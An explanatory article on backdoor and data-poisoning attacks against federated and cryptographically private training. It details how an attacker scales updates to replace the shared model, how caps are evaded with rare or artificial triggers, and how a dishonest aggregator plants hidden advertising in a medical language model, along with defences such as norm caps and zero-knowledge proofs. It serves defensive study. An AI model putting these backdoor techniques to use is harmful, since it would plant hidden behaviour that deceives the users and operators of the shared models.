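# Backdoors that survive private training, and how to remove them from the finished model

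## Backdoors, shared training and the tools that keep it private

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a pattern of pixels, a phrase, or a natural feature of what the input shows. The model works as its owner expects on all other inputs. Attackers usually plant backdoors with poisoned examples, which are training examples they have altered or mislabelled.

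Shared training can give an attacker the access needed to plant a backdoor. It lets phone owners, hospitals or firms that cannot pool their data train one model together. Cryptography can hide each participant's contribution from everyone else, including the organiser, and it hides an attacker's contribution in the same way.

### A green car and a plate of pasta

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) set out to make an image classifier label green cars as birds while it labelled everything else correctly. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, which contains 30 pictures of green cars. The simulated attacker trained on 27 of them with the label "bird", and the researchers kept the other three for testing. Each training batch of 64 pictures contained 20 mislabelled cars, and the rest were ordinary pictures with correct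 labels. The ordinary cars in the batch keep teaching the model that cars are cars, so it learns to associate the label "bird" with the green paint. Here the paint is the trigger, each mislabelled photograph is a poisoned example, and the backdoor is the association that remains in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

Their language experiment used a model that suggests the next word as a person types. The attacker wanted it to suggest "delicious" after a user typed "pasta from Astoria is". The attacker took ordinary stretches of text, replaced the end of each with the trigger sentence, and trained the model only on its guess at the last word, which left its other predictions nearly unchanged. Other target words in the experiment were brand names, which seem less harmless than an adjective. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues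 (2020), describes trigger phrases that make a language model produce offensive text, and backdoors that make a coding model suggest insecure code.

The green car and the pasta sentence can trigger a backdoor without anyone tampering with the input once the model is in use. Researchers call such backdoors semantic. Other triggers require someone to alter the input. Goldblum and colleagues cite a model that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a small yellow sticker on it.

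### Poisoned examples are not adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker crafts after training to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker might shift the pixels in a photograph of a car, by amounts too small to notice, until the classifier labels it "bird". This leaves the model's weights unchanged. A poisoned example is part of the training data, so training on it changes the weights. That change is the backdoor, and it remains in the model after the poisoned examples are gone.

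A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each class. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that an adversarial example exploits the existing borders between regions, while a backdoor attack moves them. They imagine an attacker who wants self-driving cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. To do this with adversarial changes, he would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. If he put a semantic backdoor in the shared model instead, every car running the model would make the mistake without any change to the billboards.

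People use the terms "adversarial example" and "poisoned example" loosely, partly because attackers sometimes combine the two techniques. Goldblum and colleagues describe attackers who make adversarial changes to training pictures before adding the trigger, so that the labels look correct to a human inspector. These pictures are still poisoned examples because they act through training, so a backdoor "planted by adversarial examples" is one planted by poisoned examples.

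### One round of federated learning

The commonest form of shared training is federated learning, in which the data stay with the participants. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it for phones, whose photographs and typed text are useful for training and too private to collect. A server coordinates the work in rounds:

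1. The server picks a random subset of the participants and sends them the current model.
2. Each of them trains the model for a few passes over its own data.
3. Each sends back an update, the difference between the weights it ended with and the weights it received.
4. The server averages the updates, counting participants with more data more heavily, adds the average to the current model and begins again.

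In symbols:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{N_t}\,\Delta_k, \qquad N_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ is the set of participants in that round, $n_k$ is the number of examples that participant $k$ holds, and $\Delta_k$ is its update. The fractions add up to one. Suppose three hospitals hold 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 records, and one weight is 0.40. Their updates to it are +0.10, −0.10 and +0.05. The server adds 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03, and the weight moves to 0.43. It does the same for every other weight, often millions of them.

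Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a simpler variant that ignores the amounts of data:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k \in S_t}\Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of participants, and $\eta$ controls how far the model moves in each round. In their image experiment, $n$ was 100 and $\eta$ was 1, so each update entered the model at a hundredth of its size. This scaling removes most of a poisoned update's effect unless the attacker multiplies the update beforehand to compensate.

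Averaging the weights of separately trained networks often gives nothing useful. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, using 600 images for each. The average of the two performed badly when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated learning relies on this benefit of a shared starting point, since everyone in a round starts from the same model.

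Participants' data differ in kind as well as amount. A phone holds what one person types, and some people type far more than others. McMahan and colleagues also point out that phones of American and British English speakers tend to be plugged in, and so available for training, at different hours. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts the differences into labels, features and quantities. For hospitals, that could mean a different mix of diagnoses, different scanners, and more or fewer patients. Updates from honest participants therefore differ, sometimes greatly, so an unusual update is not in itself evidence of an attack.

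### What each privacy tool hides, and from whom

Federated learning by itself only keeps the raw data with the participants. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) notes that basic systems do not necessarily anonymise anything and offer limited protection against a malicious server. Updates can reveal a good deal about the data, as *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) shows with the example of a next-word model that takes the last typed word as its input. Common designs have at least one weight for each word in the vocabulary that changes only if the participant typed that word, so anyone who can read the update can tell which words the participant typed. The server needs only the total of the updates, however, so it does not have to see individual ones.

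Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server this total and hides each update from the server and the other participants. In the design of Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Suppose three participants have the secret values 5, 7 and 9, and arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first and second agree on 40, the first and third on 13, and the second and third on 88. The first sends 5 + 40 + 13 = 58, the second sends 7 − 40 + 88 = 55, and the third sends 9 − 13 − 88 = −92, which wraps around to 8. Each message looks random, but together they add up to 121, which wraps around to 21, the true sum. In the full protocol, if up to a third of the participants drop out, the rest can help repair the total. Bonawitz and colleagues analysed servers that snoop or lie, but assumed that participants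 follow the protocol honestly.

Secure aggregation is a form of secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute any function they have agreed on, not just a sum. It hides each party's input from the others and reveals only the agreed output and whatever people can infer from it. Many protocols split each secret into shares, so that anyone with enough shares can rebuild the secret, but fewer shares reveal nothing about it. A group willing to do the extra computation can run the entire training this way, so that even the total for each round stays secret.

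Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on numbers it cannot read. A server can add encrypted updates and obtain the encrypted total. This hides the updates from whoever does the computing but not from whoever holds the key, so designers often split the key among several parties. The extra work is a serious drawback for the long lists of weights in federated learning, as *Flamingo* (2023), a paper on secure aggregation over many rounds, explains. Google's newest system for collecting statistics from phones works on a related principle. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a server that adds encrypted contributions without decrypting them, and a key that can decrypt only the total. The paper presents the system as a tool for measuring how models perform on phones rather than for training them.

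All these methods protect the computation and leave open what the finished model gives away, which can include memorised pieces of the training data. Differential privacy addresses that. It is a limit on how much any one contributor can change the result, and it hides a contributor's influence from anyone who later examines the model. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two collections of data $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one contributor, and any set $R$ of possible results,

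$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta$$

Smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. Engineers usually get there by capping the size of each contribution and adding random noise, which can also weaken some backdoors. Xu, in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, gives the working convention that $\varepsilon = 1$ is strong and $\varepsilon = 10$ is reasonable, as long as $\delta$ is small. One person's data can make a given result about 2.7 times as likely at $\varepsilon = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\varepsilon = 10$. Who adds the noise also matters. If each phone adds its own, contributors don't have to trust the server, but the result is worse than if the server adds noise to the total. When the server adds the noise, contributors have to trust it unless another tool protects their contributions.

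A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. For example, a participant could prove to the server, or whoever else checks the proof, that the update inside an encrypted message is no larger than an agreed cap. The proof would establish only the update's size, not whether the training examples had been tampered with.

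### Two measures, and why both can be high

Researchers judge a backdoored model by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wanted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call them main-task accuracy and backdoor accuracy.

Suppose a clean classifier correctly labels 9,800 of 10,000 test photographs, or 98%. Six of the photographs show green cars, roughly the proportion in CIFAR-10, and the classifier gets all six right. A backdoored model that labels those six as birds, but is otherwise identical, gets 9,794 right. Its attack success rate is 100%, but its clean accuracy is 97.94%, which still rounds to 98%. Training the same clean model twice can easily produce a difference larger than 0.06 percentage points. If the trigger is a pattern that no ordinary photograph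 contains, the backdoor does not lower the test score at all.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured an attack success rate of almost 100% after a single attacker sent one enlarged update in one round. The update did not affect clean accuracy, and the attack success rate declined over later rounds. In the word-prediction task, attack success was much higher than clean accuracy, because learning one fixed answer to one fixed sentence is much easier than predicting English in general, where even a good model guesses the next word correctly only about 20% of the time.

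Attack success rates need careful reading. The rate for the green cars came from 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs. In a test with a pixel pattern as the trigger, a failed attack still scored 10%, because a tenth of the pictures were of birds, the attacker's chosen class. Testers can avoid this by leaving out inputs that already belong to that class.

### Where shared training is in use

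Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the clearest large-scale example. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that Google now uses federated learning with differential privacy to train every Gboard language model that learns from user data. These small models handle features such as next-word prediction, and the system relies on a trusted server.

Hospitals work on a much smaller scale. Fred Hutch, a cancer centre in Seattle, and three other American centres are trying out eight projects on a shared platform (Fred Hutch, 2026). In one, researchers want to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would benefit from early radiation. Each participating centre trains the model on about 70% of its own records behind its own firewall, a central site merges the results, and the centres test the merged model's clean accuracy on the remaining 30%. The US National Cancer Institute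 has its own network and, according to its *Federated Learning*, is paying four centres in 2026 to share adapters, small sets of added weights, for the medical language model MedGemma. The aim is to match patients to clinical trials.

Neither cancer network mentions cryptography that would hide one centre's update from the coordinator. They protect privacy by keeping records at each centre. The participants are a handful of known institutions, and NCI is drafting a member agreement with its sites. A coordinator could therefore inspect a suspicious update and ask the hospital about it. By contrast, when thousands of phones use secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of their updates.

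## Why cryptographic privacy lets a backdoor through

A protocol can fully meet cryptographers' exact definition of security and still produce a backdoored model. The definition covers what each party can learn and whether the computation is correct, but not whether the participants supplied honest data.

### The trusted party

If three hospitals all trusted one person completely, each could give that person its records in private. The person would train a model on all the records, return the model and forget everything else. Cryptographers call this arrangement the ideal world. Real hospitals have no such person, so they exchange masked or encrypted messages instead. Their protocol counts as secure if it produces the same result the trusted person would have and reveals nothing more.

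Suppose the hospitals hold the data sets $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$, and $f$ is the training procedure they have agreed on. The trusted party returns $f(D_1, D_2, D_3)$, or $f(D_1, \dots, D_m)$ when there are $m$ owners. Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022), in *SafeNet*, apply the standard definition of security to this kind of training. A protocol $\pi$ is secure if, for every attacker $A$ who controls no more than an agreed number of the computers running it, there is an attacker $S$ in the ideal world for whom

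$$\mathrm{IDEAL}[Z, S, F, \lambda] \approx \mathrm{REAL}[Z, A, \pi, \lambda]$$

Here $F$ is the trusted party, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the cryptography, for example by setting the length of its keys. $Z$ is everything outside the protocol, including whoever supplies the inputs and sees the outputs. The sign $\approx$ means that no practical test can tell the two sides apart. So an attacker can learn or cause only what an attacker could also learn or cause with the trusted party in charge.

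Now suppose the third hospital mislabels some of its records to plant a backdoor, changing its data from $D_3$ to $D_3'$. The trusted party isn't instructed to check the records, so it trains on $D_3'$ with the rest and returns $f(D_1, D_2, D_3')$, which contains the backdoor. A perfectly secure protocol returns the same model. If it returned the clean model $f(D_1, D_2, D_3)$ instead, it would fail the definition, because its output would differ from the trusted party's.

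Chaudhari and colleagues point out that earlier work on private training assumed, usually without saying so, that no attacker had influenced the data. They therefore add a second condition to the definition, which requires the trained model to classify new inputs correctly, with high probability, when an attacker has poisoned the data of up to $t$ of the $m$ owners. This condition must be separate because a protocol can satisfy the first condition and fail the second.

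A defence can still run under the cryptography, but it has to be part of $f$. The parties might agree on a function that caps the size of every update or, as Chaudhari and colleagues propose, one that has separately trained models vote. The protocol will then compute that function as faithfully as it would plain training.

### Three participants and one weight

In secure aggregation, $f$ is only a sum, so a small example can show the problem. Suppose three participants are training a model with a single weight. Two are honest and send updates of 0.1 and −0.1. The third sends 3.0 and wants the weight to rise by 1.0, which would install its backdoor. A real backdoor involves many weights, but the arithmetic is the same for each.

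The participants write their updates in tenths, as 1, −1 and 30, and their arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. The pairwise masks, which cancel out, are 412 for the first and second participants, 257 for the first and third, and 638 for the second and third.

| Participant | Update, in tenths | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | + 412 + 257 | 670 |
| Second | −1 | − 412 + 638 | 225 |
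| Third | 30 | − 257 − 638 | 135 (−865, wrapped around) |

The server receives 670, 225 and 135. The smallest number, 135, hides the poisoned update. The messages add up to 1,030, which wraps around to 30, or 3.0 in the original units. The server divides by three and raises the weight by 1.0, exactly as the third participant wanted.

Three honest participants who each sent 1.0 would have produced the same total of 3.0. An attacker who sent 3.0 and two honest participants whose values summed to zero would also have produced it. Secure aggregation guarantees that the server cannot tell these cases apart, so if the server could pick out the attacker's 3.0, the protocol would be flawed.

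Averaging is fragile even without the masks. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a result that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one participant who sends whatever it likes. A linear combination, such as an average, multiplies each update by a fixed number and adds the results. If the server multiplies the third update by some fraction, the third participant can cancel this by dividing its update by the same fraction before sending it. Without masks, however, the server would have seen a 3.0 next to a 0.1 and a −0.1, and could have flagged the 3.0.

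### Enlarging the update

Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked out how large the attacker's update has to be in general. In their version of federated averaging, the server multiplies the sum of the updates by $\eta/n$. Let $x$ be the weights the attacker wants the shared model to have after the round. Solving for the attacker's update $\Delta_a$ gives

$$\Delta_a = \frac{n}{\eta}(x - w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k \;\approx\; \frac{n}{\eta}(x - w_t)$$

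The attacker cannot see the honest updates, but he can usually ignore them because they point in different directions and mostly cancel out as training nears its end. In the example with one weight, $n$ is 3, $\eta$ is 1 and $x - w_t$ is 1.0, so the formula gives 3.0. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement, because the attacker's model replaces the shared one after averaging.

Work on this problem began with their experiments, first published in 2018. In the image task, the server chose 10 of the 100 participants at random for each round. An attacker who multiplied his update by 100 needed only one poisoned round to reach almost 100% backdoor accuracy. For comparison, they also tried an attacker who poisoned his data in the ordinary way and sent the resulting update without scaling it up. A single round of this attack failed because averaging diluted the update too much.

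They then measured average success over 100 rounds for attackers who controlled several participants. In the image task, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants and enlarged their updates did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned data. The word-prediction task had 83,293 participants, each a Reddit user, and controlling 0.01% of them, or about eight, was enough for 50% backdoor accuracy. The server chose 100 users per round, so on average it would pick one of those eight only about once in 100 rounds, and the result therefore depends on very few poisoned updates.

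The paper gives two figures for how many participants ordinary data poisoning would have needed to match those eight. The introduction gives 400, while the results section gives 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,080. Enlarging the updates therefore reduced the number of participants the attacker needed by a factor of 50 on the first figure and 260 on the second.

One enlarged update can also carry several backdoors. When the attacker trained on ten trigger sentences at once, the shared model gave his chosen word at least 90% of the time for each, and its accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than one per cent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the spare capacity of large networks.

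The researchers simulated the training with small models, using 2.7 million weights for pictures and 10 million for words. They arranged the data so that only the attacker had pictures with the trigger. They found that the attack still works when honest participants have similar pictures, although the backdoor then fades from the shared model sooner. The simulation averaged the updates without encrypting them, but secure aggregation would have produced the same average and therefore the same backdoor.

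### One poisoned owner among twenty

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the attack on models trained entirely inside secure multi-party computation. The data owners split their records into secret shares and sent them to two, three or four servers, which trained one model on the combined data without being able to read it. This design has no separate updates to average, so an attacker has no update of his own to enlarge. His poisoned examples become part of the common training set.

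In the first experiment, 20 owners contributed pictures of handwritten digits, and the model learned to tell 1s from 7s. The trigger was a white pixel in the top left corner. One owner added 100 pictures of 1s that had the white pixel and the label "7". The finished model then classified all 100 of the attacker's target digits as 7s. Its clean accuracy was about 99%, and it stayed there when ten owners contributed poisoned data.

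Two of the four set-ups used protocols with semi-honest security and two used protocols with malicious security. Semi-honest security, also called passive security, protects against "honest but curious" parties, who follow the rules but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Malicious security, also called active security, also protects against parties who break the rules in any way they like. The attack worked about equally well in all four set-ups.

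The second experiment shows what the stronger protection costs. Ten owners trained a small neural network to recognise items of clothing, and one of them planted a backdoor that turned T-shirts into trousers:

| Protocol | Training time per pass over the data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three servers, semi-honest security | 565 seconds | 84.07% | 100% |
| Four servers, malicious security | 1,392 seconds | 84.12% | 100% |

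The second protocol took about two and a half times as long and gave no protection against the backdoor, because the poisoned owner broke none of its rules. He chose his own input, as every owner does, and then took no further part in the computation. Chaudhari and colleagues treat ten passes as a usual minimum, which would take almost four hours under the stronger protocol for a network with only three hidden layers. That training time helps explain why the experiments used such small models.

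The same paper includes attacks that use no trigger. The attacker picks particular test pictures in advance and relabels them in the training data. In one version, with one poisoned owner out of 20, the model misclassified 98% of the chosen digits, but its clean accuracy also fell by about 10%, which the owners could notice. The white-pixel backdoor would give them no such warning because it left clean accuracy high.

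### Detecting the update and tracing its sender

Besides failing to prevent the attack, the cryptography hides the evidence a server would need to detect a bad update or find out who sent it. *CQSA* (2026), a paper on secure aggregation, acknowledges that hiding individual updates limits the server's ability to detect misbehaving participants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that secure aggregation makes their attack easier for this reason.

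In the example with three participants, a server without secure aggregation could record that the third participant sent 3.0. With secure aggregation, it would have only the masked value, 135, which cannot be interpreted without the masks. If someone discovers the backdoor a year later, that record will not help identify who sent it. The server therefore cannot exclude the attacker and may choose the same participant again, since many shared models keep training after people start using them.

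The servers in multi-party training have the same difficulty with the training data, because they hold only shares of each picture. Nobody can search the data for 1s with a white pixel and the wrong label. If the data were readable, an investigator could at least start by inspecting the suspicious examples and checking who supplied them. *UTrace* (2024) is about what its title calls "poisoning forensics" for private collaborative learning.

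Bagdasaryan and colleagues think a server would gain little against a careful attacker by reading the updates. Honest updates vary so widely that a server that rejected every unusual one would lose much of the diversity that makes federated learning worthwhile. An attacker who knows the server's test can also train a model to pass it. The researchers built such backdoored updates and found that several plausible tests failed to distinguish them from honest updates. *GuardFed* similarly notes that many statistical outlier tests assume participants hold similar data and break down when the data differ.

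Some attackers are less careful, however. According to *GuardFed*, common attacks that aim to ruin a model's overall performance are relatively easy to detect, because their updates differ so much from honest ones. The participant who sends 3.0 among updates of 0.1 would also stand out if the masks didn't hide its update. Readable updates would also help after an attack that the server missed. Investigators who found a backdoor in the finished model could check which past updates moved the weights towards it.

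A server can also look for attacks by evaluating the combined model instead of individual updates, which is compatible with secure aggregation. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), selected participants test each new shared model on their own data and report the loss, a measure of its errors. The server uses these reports to adjust the reputations of the participants who trained in the previous round, and it then prefers participants with good reputations. This should work best against attacks that make the model worse at its ordinary task. A backdoor hardly changes the loss on ordinary data, so the server would have little reason to lower the attacker's reputation.

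### Tampering with the computation

The attackers described so far supplied bad inputs to a computation that then ran correctly. If a protocol has only semi-honest security, a party can also interfere with the computation. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) shows, in simulations on unencrypted data, that such a party can tamper with training without the others noticing, and recommends protocols with malicious security instead. Chaudhari and colleagues cite an earlier example in which malicious parties in a semi-honest protocol planted a backdoor in a support vector machine, a simple type of classifier. Malicious security helps here because it protects the computation from parties who break the rules, but the protocol still accepts whatever data the owners supply.

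### When the server is the attacker

Secure aggregation hides the participants' updates from the server, but the server still produces the model that everyone receives. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how a dishonest server could exploit this. In their hypothetical example, a cloud company runs the training of a medical question-answering system and has a secret arrangement with an advertiser. The finished system answers ordinary questions normally, but when a patient asks it to suggest a clinic, it recommends the advertiser's clinic in an otherwise plausible answer.

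They simulated this with language models of seven to eight billion weights, using medical, mental-health and legal questions. Most experiments had four participants. The server never saw the participants' data, and it altered the model only once, after the last round of training and before release. The attack success rate was close to 100% in most settings but fell to about 75% in some. Answers to ordinary questions stayed about as good as before, according to automatic measures and a language model that graded them. The medical answers that contained the advertisement received lower grades, mainly because promotion counted as bias under the grading criteria.

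When the researchers limited the server to the sum of the updates, as secure aggregation would, the attack still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The server learned enough about the participants' data from the sum to make its alterations blend in. These tests involved four or six participants, and the server might learn less from a sum over many thousands of phones. But a server can change a model it holds without learning anything about the data. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest server would often have simpler options, such as editing the model directly or changing the instructions the model receives when in use.

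Participants could ask for proof that the server had combined their updates correctly. An existing protocol, ELSA, provides such checks, but Zhu and colleagues expect it to have a large overhead for models with billions of weights. They also tested a check with less overhead, in which participants compare each new model with the one before. The dishonest server's final change was 2.4 times the average size of earlier changes in one test and 2.9 times in another, so participants who kept the earlier models could have noticed it. A server that expected this check could try to make a smaller change.

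### Proving correct training

A similar proof could work in the other direction, from the participants to the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted that the federated learning systems of their time did not verify whether participants had trained correctly. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could fill that gap. A participant would prove that it had started from the current model $w_t$, run the agreed training procedure on some data set $D$, and obtained the update it was sending:

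$$\Delta = \mathrm{Train}(w_t, D)$$

The server would learn that such a data set exists without learning what is in it. A participant with poisoned data $D'$ can follow the same procedure to obtain $\Delta' = \mathrm{Train}(w_t, D')$ and produce an equally valid proof. The proof cannot establish that a picture labeled "bird" shows a bird. Even if the participant had to commit to its data before training, it could commit to the poisoned data.

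The benefit of such a proof depends on the form of training. In federated averaging, it would prevent an attacker from multiplying his update after training, leaving him with ordinary data poisoning. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, he would then have to control about 20% of the participants instead of 1% for the same success. In the multi-party training that Chaudhari and colleagues tested, the proof would make no difference, because the servers had already run the agreed procedure correctly on the poisoned data.

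## Limiting contributions that nobody may read

Participants can build defences into the training function they agree on, but cryptography adds far more overhead to some than to others. The overhead depends mainly on how much information the defence needs about each update. Defences that compare updates need the most. A cap on size needs only the size of each update, and some defences use only votes or a total with noise added.

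### Comparing updates with one another

A server that can read the updates can replace the average with something less sensitive to extremes, such as the median change to each weight. In the example from the previous section, three participants propose changes of 0.1, −0.1 and 3.0 to a single weight. The average is 1.0, which is what the attacker wants, but the median is 0.1 and would stay the same even if the attacker sent 3,000.

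Secure aggregation hides the order of the updates, so to find the median, the parties would have to compare hidden numbers for every weight in every round. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) judge defences of this kind too resource-intensive to be practical under encryption, because they need general-purpose secure computation, while secure aggregation only needs to compute a sum.

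It is easier to check each update separately against a public reference. For example, the server can publish a direction $v$ in which it expects the model to move, and accept an update $u$ only if the two point roughly the same way:

$$\langle u, v\rangle \ge \alpha\,\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert$$

The left side multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. The double bars denote length, and $\alpha$ sets how closely the directions must agree. An update's score is the sum on the left divided by the product of the two lengths. Suppose the model has two weights, $v$ is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 0.5. An honest update of (0.3, 0.2) scores 0.83 and passes. An attacker who needs to raise the second weight by 0.5 might send (−0.1, 0.5), which scores −0.20 and fails. If he sends (0.4, 0.5) instead, the ordinary progress he has added on the first weight raises the score to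 0.62, and his full change to the second weight is accepted.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed how to run checks like this on updates that nobody can read. Each participant splits its update into secret shares, distributes them among the other participants, and adds a proof that the update passes the published check. The others verify the proof together, using only their shares. The system works as long as fewer than about a third of the participants are malicious, and it leaves updates that fail verification out of the total without stopping the round. With 100 participants, 10 of them malicious, it trained a small digit classifier in 2.4 seconds per round.

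EIFFeL's overhead rises with the square of the number of participants and in proportion to the length of the update. Zhu, Wu and colleagues reimplemented EIFFeL, whose code was not public, for *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) and measured it on a model with 10,000 weights. Each of the 100 participants needed 161 seconds of computation and 1.25 gigabytes of communication per round, while the training itself took 7.6 seconds. This test checked only the size of the update, and a more elaborate filter would add more overhead.

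### A cap on size: commit, prove, sum

Size is a natural thing to check, since enlarging the update is what lets a single attacker take over the average. Researchers measure it with a norm. The $L_2$ norm is the ordinary length of the update as a list of numbers, and the $L_\infty$ norm is its largest single entry, ignoring signs:

$$\lVert u\rVert_2 = \sqrt{u_1^2 + \dots + u_d^2} \qquad\qquad \lVert u\rVert_\infty = \max_j |u_j|$$

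Here $d$ is the number of weights. With a single weight, the two norms are the same. If the three participants agree on a cap of 0.5, the attacker can no longer send 3.0 and sends 0.5 instead. The sum is 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the weight rises by about 0.17 instead of 1.0.

The server cannot check the cap itself, and it would be pointless to ask an attacker to respect it voluntarily. RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, makes every participant prove that it has complied:

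1. **Commit.** For each number $w$ in its update, the participant draws on a secret mask $r$ and sends the pair $(g^{w}h^{r},\; g^{r})$, where $g$ and $h$ are public. This is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The server cannot see $w$, and the participant cannot change it later.
2. **Prove.** The participant attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the committed numbers stay within the cap. The server rejects an update whose proof fails, and marks the sender as corrupt.
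3. **Sum.** The server multiplies the commitments. Multiplying powers of $g$ adds their exponents, so the product contains the sum of the updates, still hidden by the sum of the masks. The participants help the server remove the combined mask, as in ordinary secure aggregation, and it obtains $g$ raised to the sum. Recovering an exponent is infeasible in general, but here the server can search for it, because the total is a fairly small number.

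The second half of each pair, $g^{r}$, lets the server check that the masks cancel out. In the example, the participants write their updates in tenths. Without this check, an attacker could commit to an update of 5, prove truthfully that it is within the cap, and then use a mask that is 25 too large. The masks would no longer cancel out, and the total would come to 30, as if there were no cap. If the check fails, the server abandons the round and starts again with other participants.

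An attacker can also cheat on a proof about the $L_2$ norm, because the cryptography uses arithmetic that wraps around. If numbers wrap around at 1,000 and the attacker sends 100, its square is 10,000, which wraps around to 0. An enormous update would then seem to have length zero. RoFL therefore requires an additional proof that each number is small enough for its square not to wrap around.

### What a cap stops

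Lycklama and colleagues tested caps on two image tasks, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In each round, the server chose 30 of 3,383 participants for the digits and 40 of 100 for CIFAR-10. The attacker controlled one participant per round and knew the cap. Some backdoors were meant to make the model mislabel common inputs, for instance by reading 7s as 1s or calling green cars birds. Others targeted inputs that honest participants rarely or never had, such as 7s written in the European style, or aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines livery, which the attacker wanted the model to call trucks.

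| Attack | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One round, common input | Stopped by an $L_2$ cap of 4.0 | Stopped by an $L_2$ cap of 5.0 |
| Every round, common input | Stopped by a cap of 1.0 | Stopped by a cap of 5.0 |
| Every round, rare input | 50% success after 75 rounds | 50% success after 500 rounds |

Without a cap, the attacker who took part in every round kept his success rate on the common inputs above 95% for digits and above 80% for CIFAR-10. The caps that stopped him barely reduced accuracy on the main task. Three attack methods designed to work within a cap all failed on common inputs when the cap was well chosen.

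The cap on update size takes some care to choose. Caps of 10 for digits and 30 for CIFAR-10 were too loose to stop the attacks, while caps of 0.1 and 1.0 slowed learning because honest participants had to shrink their updates so much. Honest updates also get smaller as the model improves, so a fixed cap that was tight at the start leaves an attacker more room later. Lycklama and colleagues suggest having participants report the sizes of their updates and setting the cap at 1.5 times the median. The median stays meaningful as long as fewer than half of the participants lie. During training, this rule gave caps between 0.24 and 0.86 for digits and between 1.96 and 2.81 for CIFAR-10.

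A cap limits each participant separately, so an attacker with more participants gets more influence. On the common digit input, attackers had almost no success when they made up 6.6% of the participants in each round, but succeeded more than half the time at 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, they had to make up half of the participants to do as well. At those shares, it made relatively little difference whether they crafted their updates or simply trained on poisoned data. The cap removes most of the benefit of tampering with updates, but attackers can still poison their training data.

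### Why rare inputs get through

In the three-participant example, the capped attacker raises the weight by 0.17 per round. If the weight affects inputs in the honest participants' own data, their training pushes it back down as the error on those inputs grows. If it affects only an input they never see, their updates to the weight stay close to zero, and after six rounds the attacker has raised it by the full 1.0 without exceeding the cap.

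This matches the results in the last row of the table. Under the same kind of cap, attacks on common inputs stayed below 10% success throughout training. Attacks on rare inputs could not succeed in one round either, but they built up slowly. Lycklama and colleagues also had the attacker submit pictures of random noise with a label of his choice. The model learned them almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds.

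A server could prevent this by making the model ignore anything that only one or two participants teach it, but useful data often come from only a few participants too. Large collections of pictures and text contain many small groups of unusual examples, such as cars photographed from odd angles, which together make up a considerable part of the data. To handle these examples correctly, a model has to learn from the few participants who hold them. A hospital that contributes the only cases of a rare disease and an attacker who contributes the only pictures of a particular aeroplane both send moderate updates that nobody else's data support or contradict. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a cap cannot block such attacks without also making the model worse at learning from unrepresentative data.

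The same weakness helps backdoors with artificial triggers. When the researchers added a pixel pattern to the common inputs, attack success under the cap rose by more than 85 percentage points for digits and by 25 for CIFAR-10. Honest participants never contribute a 7 with a particular pattern in the corner, even though a plain 7 is common. An attacker who can alter inputs later can therefore make almost any target rare.

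Lycklama and colleagues still consider caps worthwhile, because a slow attack requires the attacker to take part in round after round. They estimate that when a server draws participants at random from a very large pool, an attacker would have to compromise more than 1% of the pool to do this, or hundreds of thousands of devices in the largest systems. An attacker with one phone might be chosen once, and a cap makes that single round nearly useless to him.

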